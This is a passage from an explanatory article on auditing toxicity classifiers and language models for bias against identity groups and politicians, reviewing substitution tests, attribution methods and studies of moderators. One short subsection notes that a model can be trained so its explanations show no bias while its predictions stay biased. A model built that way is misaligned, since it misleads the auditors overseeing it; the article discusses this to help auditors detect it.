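On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Few people would call Mistral's score a false positive. Anyone using this list to look for bias should therefore separate groups such as Christians or women from groups that people join because of a hateful cause.

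### When the tests disagree

A classifier can give the same score when identity terms are swapped and still have different error rates across groups. Garg and colleagues built a version of their network in which a single placeholder replaced every listed identity term before scoring. Swapping one listed term for another could not change the score, so the substitution gap was zero. But equal scores can still be wrong. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. The average gap between groups in the share of toxic comments caught also widened, from 8.2 to 11.4 points, although the gap for harmless comments narrowed from 8.4 to 3.9. Some insults depend on which group they name, and the placeholder removed that information.

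OpenAI's moderation service showed the opposite pattern in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues. On the templates of Dixon and colleagues, its false positive rate for non-Christian religions was a tenth of its overall rate, or about one wrongly flagged sentence in 3,800. On Civil Comments, the rate for the same category was 2.32 times the overall rate. The service flagged 12,663 of 24,955 comments labeled harmless, or 51%.

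The good template result is weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the service on similar sentences. Templates also lack the arguments about religion found on a news site. The bad result on real comments doesn't prove that the service flags comments because of words such as "Muslim" either. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of its false positives from the comments, posts and templates. They found politics in 42 and biased speech against a named group in 23. The service may have been right to flag some of those texts, which would mean their labels were wrong.

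Together, the two results suggest that the name of a religion is not enough to trigger a flag in a simple sentence, but that people who discuss non-Christian religions on a news site would lose far more comments than other users. To find the cause, an auditor could take a few hundred of the flagged comments, have new raters check the labels, and swap the religion in the comments they also judge harmless. If the scores drop, the service is reacting to the religion in combination with heated language. If they don't, the topic or the tone is responsible, and a correction aimed at the religion's name would not fix the problem.

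## How reliably explanations point to biased predictions

A substitution test shows whether a group word changed a comment's score, but unlike an explanation, it requires a sensible replacement for the word. If a large attribution on "Muslim" reliably meant that the same comment about another religion would have scored differently, an auditor could rank thousands of comments by that attribution and read those at the top. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how well this works.

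### Comparing reliance with unfairness

The researchers took comments from Civil Comments and a related Jigsaw dataset that mention race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a fair reason for a high toxicity score. They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on such comments and prompted three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic.

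For every prediction, they calculated the individual unfairness, in percentage points, and how much the prediction relied on the group word according to each of 16 explanation variants. They then computed the correlation between the two for each combination of group and predicted label and averaged the absolute values. A correlation is 1 if unfairness rises in exact proportion to reliance and 0 if there is no linear relation. Because of the absolute values, even a useless method would score slightly above zero, at about 0.025 with 1,000 comments in each combination.

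The table shows some results for race on Civil Comments. Comprehensiveness is a common test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the words with the highest attributions are masked, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
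|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed average | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, signed average | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

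Occlusion did best on BERT, where its correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation in individual unfairness. The L2 norm of the gradient did best on Qwen3-4B, but its correlation of 0.32 accounts for only 10%. These two families of methods were also generally the strongest across the other models, groups and datasets.

Signed averages of gradients did much worse than L2 norms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the signs, since a signed average is only useful if it gets the direction of each word's effect right. The occlusion results support this explanation, because occlusion takes its signs from actual changes in the score, and dropping them made little difference. The weak result also applies to the usual way of using integrated gradients, which is to sum the values within each word's embedding. A sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, so it has the same correlation,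 0.04 on Qwen3-4B.

Kernel SHAP took less than half as long per comment as occlusion, which scores a comment about once per word. This suggests that Kernel SHAP ran on very few samples, and its poor results might have improved with a longer run.

Faithfulness did not predict which methods would find bias. On BERT, the signed version of integrated gradients was more than twice as comprehensive as the L2 version but had a lower correlation. Attention had low comprehensiveness and one of the highest correlations. The two measures differ because comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of all the words in a comment, most of which have nothing to do with any group, and is computed by masking words instead of replacing one group with another. A practitioner who picks the explanation method with the best published faithfulness score may therefore pick a poor one for detecting bias.

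### How much of the agreement is built in

Occlusion measures how much the score changes after deleting the group word, and individual unfairness measures how much it changes after replacing that word with another group's name. Both compare an altered text with the same original, so they would agree to some extent even if deleting a word and replacing it had unrelated effects.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size. Let *A* be the original score, *B* the score after deletion and *C* the score after replacement. Suppose that, apart from what the three texts have in common, the scores vary independently with the same variance σ². Then

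cov(*A* − *B*, *A* − *C*) = σ² and var(*A* − *B*) = var(*A* − *C*) = 2σ²

so the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. Individual unfairness is an absolute value, and if occlusion is too, the correlation falls to about 0.22 for normally distributed scores. BERT's 0.66 is far above that, but Qwen3-4B's 0.26 is not. Real scores won't fit these assumptions exactly, and the shared part is not pure illusion, because a group word with an unusually strong effect will stand out against any alternative. Still, a good part of occlusion's success is arithmetic.

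Gradients are better evidence, because computing them involves no altered text. But gradients and individual unfairness both tend to be small when a score is close to 0 or 1, because probabilities level off there. Ranking comments by the gradient on the group word may therefore partly just separate borderline predictions from confident ones. A simple control would be to rank the same comments by how close their scores are to 0.5. If that identified individual unfairness equally well, the attribution on the group word would add no useful information.

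Another, more practical objection is that reliance covers only the words on the auditor's list, and the auditor can run a substitution test on most of those. With two groups, the test requires scoring each comment one more time, and it measures individual unfairness directly instead of through a proxy. In the timings by Wang and colleagues, explaining one comment with Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds with gradients and 4.2 seconds with occlusion. Reliance is most useful where a swap would produce nonsense or change the meaning, but in those cases individual unfairness is a poor measure for testing it.

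The list doesn't have to be complete, at least for gender. Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test listing only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The correlations hardly changed. But these pronouns appear in many comments about men and women, and no five words are as common in comments about Muslims or gay people.

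### Asking a language model instead

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be simpler. Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions for comments about race, using Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or bias had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked it for the five words that had influenced the answer most, and flagged the prediction if a group word was among them. For comparison, they also flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradient norm on a group word. The last column is calculated from the others.

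| Method | Flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, rest | Share of all unfairness that was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | 0.06% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

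Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no verdicts were misleading, since the 86 predictions it flagged were far less unfair than the rest. The predictions GPT-OSS-120B flagged were more unfair on average, but it missed most of the unfairness. Asking the models for words worked better than asking for a verdict, and the larger model was no better than the smaller one at this task. Allowing ten words instead of five lowered the correlation with unfairness for both models.

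The gradient norm performed clearly best. It is most useful for deciding which comments to skip. The 2,000 comments it didn't flag had an average unfairness of 0.09, so an auditor could ignore them and miss almost nothing. It is less good at identifying the worst cases. The correlation between its flag and individual unfairness was only 0.19, so many flagged predictions must show little unfairness. If most unflagged predictions are close to 0 or 1, a simple confidence cutoff might have achieved much of the same separation.

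The comparison also puts the judges at a disadvantage, because they had only one comment and one answer and had to predict how the score would change in a version they were not shown. A model that could run the swaps could measure the change directly. Both judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models, but a model's assessment of its own bias clearly cannot replace a test.

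### Choosing between models

Reliance worked much worse for choosing the fairest of several models. For each trained classifier, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions, one ordinary and six corrected for bias in different ways. For each language model, they compared four prompts. They used a validation set of 200 to 500 comments to rank the versions or prompts by average reliance, and checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on separate test comments. As a baseline, they also ranked them by individual unfairness on the validation set.

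No explanation method matched the baseline consistently. The baseline ranked all four prompts correctly for the language models in the main experiment, and it was the best at finding the fairest version of every kind of model. It also often takes less computation. Neither the explanations nor the validation gaps predicted test-set gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups better than chance, so this failure was not specific to explanations.

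Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting a model changes how its attributions behave, which makes them hard to compare with those of another model. In a hypothetical example, Model 1 gives a comment a score of 0.40 whichever group it names and 0.10 with the group word deleted, so its occlusion value is 0.30 and its individual unfairness is zero. Model 2 scores the same comment 0.25 for one group, 0.15 for the other and 0.10 with the word deleted, so its occlusion values are 0.15 and 0.05. Ranking the models by how little they rely on the group word would favor Model 2, even though only Model 1 treats the groups equally.

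Gradients also have a problem of scale. Doubling every number in a network's word embeddings and halving them again in the next step leaves every score unchanged, but halves the gradients with respect to the embeddings. This doesn't matter within one model, because the same scale applies to every comment.

### Models that have already been corrected

Developers can train a model so that its explanations show no sign of bias while its predictions remain biased. If a model has been trained to give identity terms small attributions, a small attribution on "Black" is weak evidence that the model is fair.

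Wang and colleagues checked whether explanations could still be used to detect biased predictions in BERT models they had trained to rely less on race words. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods worked almost as well as before, and in some cases their correlations with individual unfairness rose. Attention worked much less well, especially in models trained to put less attention on the race words. Integrated gradients also got worse when the training had used gradients.

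An auditor should therefore not check a correction with the method that produced it. Occlusion is a good second check, and a substitution test is a better one because it depends only on the model's scores. These results come from models whose developers were trying to make them fairer, so they provide little evidence about developers who are trying to hide something.

### Models that reason before they answer

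Wang and colleagues excluded language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, because the verdict depends mainly on that reasoning.

This follows from how such models work. The model reads the comment *x*, writes some reasoning *r*, and then produces the answer *y* from both:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "This comment attacks Muslims." The answer "toxic" now follows from that sentence. If an auditor deletes "Muslims" from the comment but leaves the reasoning in place, the answer will probably stay the same, and the word gets an attribution near zero. Its influence is real, but it went through *r*. Gradients have the same blind spot, because they can't pass through the choice of one written word over another.

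To capture the whole effect, the auditor has to delete the word and let the model reason from scratch, but the result then varies from run to run. If the model calls a comment toxic in 60% of runs with the word and 50% without it, 100 runs of each version give a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 7, which is too imprecise to rule out chance. With 400 runs of each, the standard error falls to 3.5. At that precision, occluding each word of a 40-word comment in turn would take 16,400 runs, while swapping one group word for another takes 800. For these models, a substitution test on a few suspect words is the realistic option.

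### Cues that nobody suspected

All the detection results above assume that the auditor already knows which words to look at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in one class of the training images (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) so that the model learned to rely on it, and compared its explanations with those of a sound model.

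When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, the explanations highlighted it, but they also falsely highlighted it for sound models that ignored it. None of the methods detected the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. On images without the tag, users could not tell from the explanations that the model had a fault. The explanations of the faulty and sound models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 out of 1 for three of the four attribution methods on the hand X-rays. But someone auditing a single model has no sound version to compare it with.

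Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. With two of the three kinds, they gave the sound model a 4. The explanations made them a little more wary of the faulty model, but they did not reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median of 2.

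A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a different way to compare explanations from affected and unaffected models, and argued that some methods may reveal unknown cues. Neither paper answers the question for toxicity classifiers. A planted word in a comment is easier to see than a blur in a photograph because a word-level explanation scores each word separately, but dialect, tone and topic are harder to see because they usually aren't confined to one word.

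Work on text suggests that visible cues can be detected if one knows which words to check. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy fell by 33 points on average when a review contained the actor linked to the opposite label. LIME distinguished the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. So did the researchers' own method, which traces the prediction back through the attention components that push towards a label. It needed one pass through the network, while LIME used 3,000 altered copies of the text. But the test compared attributions on names whose positions the researchers already knew, so nobody had to find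 the names among all the other words.

A more promising approach to unknown cues does not use attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read training texts without their labels and propose patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in both halves of the data. A second language model then edits each of these patterns out of real texts, and they test whether the classifier's prediction changes.

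On Civil Comments, the method produced ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, which together covered all of the dataset's eight groups except "male" and "female", though nobody had supplied a list. A plain ranking of the words most associated with toxicity found none of the eight, because insults filled its top ten. Edits that removed overlapping patterns together showed that both BERT and RoBERTa use all ten patterns.

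One of the ten was derogatory language, which is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The procedure can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that the procedure misses cues that a short program can't express, such as topic or style, and that each edit may change other things in the text.

### Whether people judge better with explanations

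Platforms might also show moderators the highlighted words in the hope that they catch the classifier's mistakes. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this with 480 crowd workers. The workers guessed what share of a panel had found each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers picked many comments that the model got wrong so that there would be errors to catch.

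| What the workers saw | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Neither the predictions nor the highlights improved the workers' accuracy. Highlights on their own made workers miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, and both changes were statistically significant. This is probably because the model highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless, and workers took the lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was fine. When workers already had the prediction, highlights saved them about two seconds per comment.

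Professionals may benefit more from a better explanation format. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Marking which words named the target and which contained the attack cut the average decision time of 18.1 seconds by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, without changing accuracy. Quoting the general rule that the post broke had no effect. Human annotators produced the markings, and the researchers deliberately made about one in five wrong. Half of the wrong markings were on posts that broke no rule, and half gave the wrong reason for a post that did. The best available program for producing such markings scored only 53% on the F1 measure of accuracy, so a real system would have helped less.

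Both experiments asked people to judge the post, which is a different task from noticing that a model is unfair. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that noticing unfairness doesn't automatically lead to fairer decisions. Their 350 participants judged loan applications with advice from a model biased against women. In one version the model used the applicant's gender, and in the other it used the applicant's university, which revealed gender when it was a women's college. Explanations helped people notice the bias only when the model used gender directly. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who didn't, apparently because the explanations made the biased advice look reasoned.

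In the university version, telling participants about the bias and the link between colleges and gender, in addition to showing them the explanations, made their decisions fairer. For toxicity, this suggests giving moderators a specific warning as well as a highlighted word, such as that the classifier scores comments about Islam too high. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a later experiment on parole decisions, also found that explanations designed around fairness helped only slightly and did not significantly reduce people's tendency to follow the model's advice.

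Wang and colleagues showed annotators explanations for predictions on 48 comments about race and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for absolute occlusion values, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for signed occlusion. The correlation was only 0.12 for gradient times input with the L2 norm, although annotators found those explanations the easiest to interpret. With 48 comments, the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, so the order of the methods could easily change in a larger study. Four of the six annotators found explanations without signs more helpful, which favors showing people who are looking for bias how strongly each word counted, without the direction.

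## Politician names and other named people

A list of fifty identity terms covers many of the group words that commenters use, but they mention too many people to list, so an auditor can test only a sample of names. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) used 1,319 politicians' names in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, and comment sections also discuss singers, judges, murder suspects and other commenters.

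Most names are also rare, so chance has more influence on what a classifier learns about them. Suppose 1,000 names occur in ten training comments each, and 8% of comments are toxic whoever they mention. By chance, about 40 of the names will have at least three toxic comments out of ten. A classifier can learn to link those names with toxicity even though commenters treat all 1,000 people alike.

A classifier's associations with politicians' names also go out of date. Civil Comments closed in 2017, so a classifier trained on its comments learned how people wrote about politicians around the time of the 2016 US election. Politicians who entered public life later don't appear in those comments, although the classifier's underlying language model may have learned associations with their names from other text.

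Some names also carry meaning. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. The name in the first sentence works as an insult, so a toxicity classifier that ignored it would miss the attack. Equal scores for all names are therefore the right goal only in sentences where the name merely identifies a person.

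### Swapping names in real comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with four sentences that differ only in the name. A toxicity model scored them on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sentiment model on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Name after "I hate" | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |

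With a threshold of 0.75, a site would flag the first two sentences and publish the other two. The sentiment model ranks the names differently, scoring the sentence about Rihanna as the most negative of the four, although it is the least toxic. We can therefore learn little from an audit of one model about how another will treat the same names. The paper doesn't name its toxicity model, but *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) identifies it as Perspective.

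To measure the effect on real text, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a third-person singular pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced one pronoun in each comment with a series of names, one at a time, and scored every version. Comments that already contain a name may be about subjects associated with that person's culture or background, and starting from pronouns avoids this problem.

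The names belonged to controversial people, chosen based on how often Wikipedia users edited their pages. Four measures summarize the results. In these measures, *x* is a comment with its original pronoun, *x*ₙ is the same comment with name *n* in place of the pronoun, and *f* is the score.

- Score sensitivity of a name = average over comments of [*f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*)]
- Score deviation = average over comments of the standard deviation of *f*(*x*ₙ) across names
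- Score range = average over comments of [highest *f*(*x*ₙ) − lowest *f*(*x*ₙ)]
- Label distance = average over names of [1 − |*T* ∩ *T*ₙ| / |*T* ∪ *T*ₙ|]

In the last formula, *T* is the set of comments that the model marks as toxic with the pronoun, and *T*ₙ is the set it marks as toxic with the name. The fraction divides the number of comments in both sets by the number in at least one of them.

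| Source | Toxicity: deviation | Toxicity: range | Sentiment: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.360 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.376 |
| Fitocracy | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.364 |

For a typical comment, the highest-scoring name gave a toxicity score 0.10 to 0.12 above the lowest-scoring one. The sentiment model was more sensitive to names. Its scale is twice as long, but even when halved, the same difference was 0.18 to 0.21.

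The range tends to grow with the number of names tested, because a longer list is more likely to include a name with an extreme score. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.022, the expected range is about 0.07 for ten names and about 0.11 for a hundred. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is the better measure for comparing studies.

On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors had higher scores than musicians and athletes. Prabhakaran and colleagues hid the individual names because they are sensitive, so readers can't check whether one party's politicians scored higher than another's. The list contains only controversial people, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary politician's name.

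Even an average shift of 0.03 can change labels. The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40 across thresholds. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this to mean that a name could reverse roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels. That interpretation is imprecise because the measure also counts comments that become toxic. Suppose the model labels 100 comments toxic when they contain the pronoun, and replacing it with a name removes ten of them and adds ten others. The two sets share 90 of 110 comments, which gives a distance of 0.18, although only 10% of the original toxic labels disappeared.

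Names shifted the scores of mildly worded comments more than those of very toxic ones, and the size of the shift had a correlation of −0.48 with the original score. Yet the label distance was high even at high thresholds. Few comments score above a high threshold, so a few changes can produce a large distance. If the model marks only ten comments as toxic, losing one and gaining one also gives a distance of 0.18.

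### What the pronoun baseline mixes together

Comparing a name with a pronoun measures two effects at once. The model may react to the presence of any name, and it may also react to this person in particular:

*f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*) = [average over names − *f*(*x*)] + [*f*(*x*ₙ) − average over names]

Suppose "I hate him" had scored 0.70, a number invented for this example. The four names in the "I hate" sentences average 0.78, so a typical name would add 0.08. Taylor Swift's score of 0.74 is 0.04 above the pronoun's but 0.04 below the average for the names. An auditor who compared her name only with the pronoun would conclude that it raises the toxicity score, but would miss that it does so less than the average name.

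The gap between two names avoids this problem because the pronoun score cancels out. The Reddit names with the largest and smallest shifts therefore differ by about 0.05, whatever effect names have in general. The deviation and range don't use the pronoun score either. The label distance does use it, so part of that distance may come from comments whose label would have changed with any name.

### An explanation without a swap

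Word-level explanations could show which names are worth testing by substitution. In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied SHAP and integrated gradients to it. The classifier was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but labeling every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate. It flagged 314 comments as toxic, and 118 of them (38%) were false positives.

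The paper describes these false positives as political or emotional comments that contained strong trigger words but no harassment. It doesn't report how many were political or how many named a politician. A simple first check would have been to compare the share of comments naming politicians among the 118 false positives with the share among the 3,566 harmless comments that passed.

Dhara and Sheth discuss the example of a sarcastic comment: "'Lady' Hillary sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". They write that in such cases SHAP sometimes puts most of the weight on a single word, such as a swear word or political jargon, but they don't say which word that was here. It could be "Hillary", but "deplorable", "poor" and the mocking "Lady" are also plausible.

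Even a large attribution on "Hillary" would prove little unless a tester also replaced the name and scored the comment again. Another politician's name would spoil the joke, because "deplorable" alludes to Hillary Clinton's 2016 remark about Donald Trump's supporters. A tester could instead replace "'Lady' Hillary" with "she" and with several invented names, and separately replace "deplorable" with "ordinary". If the score falls only when "deplorable" is replaced, the name is not the main cause.

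The label is debatable too. The comment mocks a real person, and with the usual cutoff of 0.5, almost half its raters could have agreed with the classifier.

Maiorova and Suryo Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify on about 337,000 comments from political TikTok posts. A comment calling Trump mentally insane scored 0.9, while one contrasting Taylor Swift's success with an unnamed man's descent into dementia scored 0.0005. The comments also differ in wording, capital letters and directness, so their scores don't show how Detoxify treats either name.

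### Politicians' names in language models

The largest swap test of politicians' names measured sentiment, not toxicity. Elbouanani and colleagues inserted 1,319 names into each of 450 sentences from European news coverage, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. They asked seven language models which of these three labels described the sentence's attitude towards the named person, and repeated the test in six languages. This gave 593,550 predictions for each combination of model and language, or nearly 25 million in total.

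If the sentence alone determined the answer, all 1,319 names would get the same label. To measure departures from this, Elbouanani and colleagues used entropy, which is zero when all labels agree and rises as they become more mixed:

inconsistency = (1/*m*) · Σ *H*(*Y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of sentences, and *H*(*Y*ᵢ) is the entropy of the labels for sentence *i* across all names. If a model labels a sentence neutral for 90% of the names and negative for the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

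Every model labeled politicians inconsistently in every language tested. The models tended to label politicians from the left and center more positively and those from the right and far right more negatively. Larger models were more biased than smaller models from the same family, so switching to a more capable model does not remove the bias. The bias was also stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

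| Politician | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | −0.81 |
| Joseph Stalin | −0.34 |
| Marine Le Pen | −0.28 |
| Donald Trump | −0.23 |
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.12 |
| John F. Kennedy | +0.13 |

Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country for each politician, to separate politics from other features of a name. With the invented names, the political differences largely disappeared, but some smaller differences remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and several invented men called Vladimir were among the lowest, at around −0.04 to −0.06. The invented names are a better baseline than a pronoun because every version then contains a full name.

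Two details weaken the results for particular people. The prompt included nine labeled examples, and the only one about Marine Le Pen was negative, which may have lowered her score. Elbouanani and colleagues tried to exclude sentences that a name swap would make false or absurd, and rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF, but they kept one recommending that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. Replacing Mussolini with a modern politician changes the accusation, so different answers for that sentence don't necessarily indicate bias.

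Elbouanani and colleagues leave hate speech detection to future work, and their numbers can't be applied to toxicity because a sentence can be negative about a politician without being abusive. Their study shows that language models have strong associations with individual politicians, and that these affect a task in which the results should depend only on the sentence.

### Names that signal a nationality

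A name can affect a classifier's output even if the person isn't famous. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) used a program to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets. They replaced these with common names from different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They then ran four widely used Twitter classifiers, for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language.

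The table shows the change in the number of texts that got each label, compared with the original tweets.

| Origin of the names | Hate | Offensive | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% |
| Germany | +19.0% | +3.3% | −0.2% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% |
| Spain | +6.0% | +2.7% | −0.4% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% |

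No nationality's names fare worst in every category. British names raise hate predictions the most, while Moroccan names sharply raise predictions of anger and lower predictions of offensive language.

The hate figures make small changes look large. The increase of 23.5% for British names corresponds to a fall of only 0.2% in texts labeled as not hateful, so the change affected about one text in 500. Every increase in the paper's hate column is a multiple of 0.5 points, which would happen if the baseline were 200 texts, or just four original tweets in 50 versions each. If so, a different sample of tweets could easily change the ranking of countries.

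The original tweets are also an imperfect baseline. Substituting names from any country made the sentiment scores more negative, which Barriere and Cifuentes attribute partly to the new names fitting the tweets less well. Comparing one country's names with another's avoids most of this problem.

They also tested whether the sentiment model scored unfamiliar names less favorably. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Among versions of the same tweet, perplexity had a correlation of −0.14 with positive sentiment and +0.11 with negative sentiment. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the difference between names, but only a small part.

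The nationality results mean that swapping one politician's name for another in a test can change more than the person named. Replacing Diane Abbott, a Black woman from the Labour Party, with Boris Johnson changes party, race and gender at once, and any of these could affect the score.

### Parties and politicians in moderation systems

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have swapped politicians' names in a current moderation system and reported the resulting toxicity scores. The closest tests use the names of parties or their supporters.

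The template test by Fasching and Lelkes included Democrats, Republicans, "MAGAs" and "RINOs" (short for "Republicans in name only") among its 125 groups. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about Republicans an average hate score above 0.1, but its average for all positive sentences without slurs was also around 0.1, so this is not strong evidence of party bias. Across the seven systems, hateful sentences about ideological groups averaged 0.557, compared with 0.786 for racial groups. That difference may reflect the companies' policies, but a gap between two parties would be harder to justify that way.

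*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, did report such a gap in an older test of OpenAI's moderation model, as it stood in January 2023. The model gave higher hate scores to insults about Democrats than to the same insults about Republicans. The test combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence patterns, giving 6,764 sentences per group. Party affiliation accounted for only about 2.4% of the variation in scores, so the choice of insult and sentence pattern mattered far more. Because all the sentences were hostile, the test measured how well the model protected each party's supporters, but not how often it flagged harmless comments about them. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

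Party labels can also change how language models classify political statements. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four language models whether each of 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. They presented each statement without a party label and with each of four party labels. The Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) raised that of "negative" by 17.2 points.

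Ten human coders who had done the same task earlier responded only to the labels of the Greens and the FPÖ, while the language models also responded to those of the two center parties. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same statistical model for both groups, the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 22 points for the human coders and 46 points for the language models. These larger figures apply to a statement of average tone, where a label can easily change the answer, while the 13.9 points is an average over all 200 statements.

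Using a party label is sometimes reasonable, because "We stand for a modern immigration policy" may well mean different things coming from the Greens and the FPÖ. But whether "[Name] lied about the budget" is abusive should depend much less on the politician's party.

The instructions given to a language model can add party bias. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models judge arguments critical of political groups while playing people from the far economic left or right. In a persona study reported by eCommerceNews Australia, models judged criticism of their assigned side more harshly than criticism of its opponents. A test of politicians' names should therefore use the site's exact prompt.

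### Politicians attract different amounts of abuse

A difference in average scores between comments about two politicians doesn't show that a classifier is biased, because one of them may really receive more abuse. The best detailed evidence comes from the UK. In *Hostility Detection in UK Politics*, Pandya, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected tweets to and from Members of Parliament (MPs) between November 2020 and December 2022. They had 3,320 tweets concerning 18 MPs labeled by three annotators each.

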